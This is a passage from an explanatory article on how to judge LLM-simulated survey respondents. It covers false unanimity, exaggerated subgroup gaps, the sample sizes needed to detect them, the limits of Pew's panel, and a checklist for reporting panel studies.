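False unanimity is easy to detect. Suppose every synthetic respondent gives the most common answer to a question, but only 40% of people would choose it. The total variation distance is 0.60, yet a majority-vote score would give full credit. Nine people would usually be enough to expose the error, because a random panel of nine would be unanimous for that answer only about once in 4,000 draws. Exaggerated group differences are much harder to catch. Suppose half of the city's adults are women and half are men, and the true and synthetic results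 are:

| | Women who say yes | Men who say yes | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Synthetic respondents | 75% | 45% | 60% |

The synthetic survey matches the city's overall split exactly, but it shows a gender gap of 30 points when the actual gap is 4. Its estimate for each gender is off by 13 points, whereas guessing 60% for both would be off by only 2.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that this kind of failure is common. The study compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and the models predicted particular groups' answers less accurately than the survey average would have. They were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, including ethnic minorities and people with less education or lower incomes. But the models didn't always exaggerate the differences between groups. On some topics they understated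 them, so shrinking all the predicted differences wouldn't fix the problem.

A panel of four women and five men would measure the gender gap with a margin of about 64 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a 4-point gap from a 30-point gap. In one wave of Pew's panel in June 2026, 3,488 of the 4,069 people invited responded, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). The margin of error was 1.8 points for the whole sample, which implies about 3.6 points for the gap between two equal halves. For a group making up a tenth of the sample, or about 350 people, the margin would be about 6 points. A survey of this size can therefore reveal large errors about fairly small groups.

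Pew's panel isn't a perfect standard either. Its 86% response rate counts only existing members. The cumulative rate, which also accounts for people who declined to join or later left, was 3%. A difference of two or three points between AI and a Pew survey could therefore be partly Pew's error, but non-response is unlikely to explain near-unanimous answers. Surveying people is also Pew's and Verasight's work, which gives them some reason to prefer human respondents. Ratto found similar results across ten surveys, which makes this less of a concern.

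### A reporting checklist

The gaps in these studies suggest what a panel study should report:

1. **Population and recruitment.** Name the target population, how raters joined, and how many people declined, if known. A study that calls its panel representative should list the characteristics that match.
2. **Raters per item.** Give the average and the smallest number, and the number of people in every group or cluster that the study compares.
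3. **Stand-ins.** If a model applies a written policy or predicts people's ratings, show how well it does without the policy and against a simple guess.
4. **Formula and reference points.** Define the score, and give the values for random answers and for human raters on the same items.
5. **Individuals and the crowd.** Report agreement with single raters as well as with any pooled ranking or majority.
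6. **Uncertainty.** Calculate margins of error that allow for a different choice of raters as well as a different choice of items.
7. **An outside check.** Compare at least one result with a probability survey or an official count, or state that no such figure exists.
8. **Individual answers.** Publish them with an anonymous identifier for each rater, so that others can calculate a different score.
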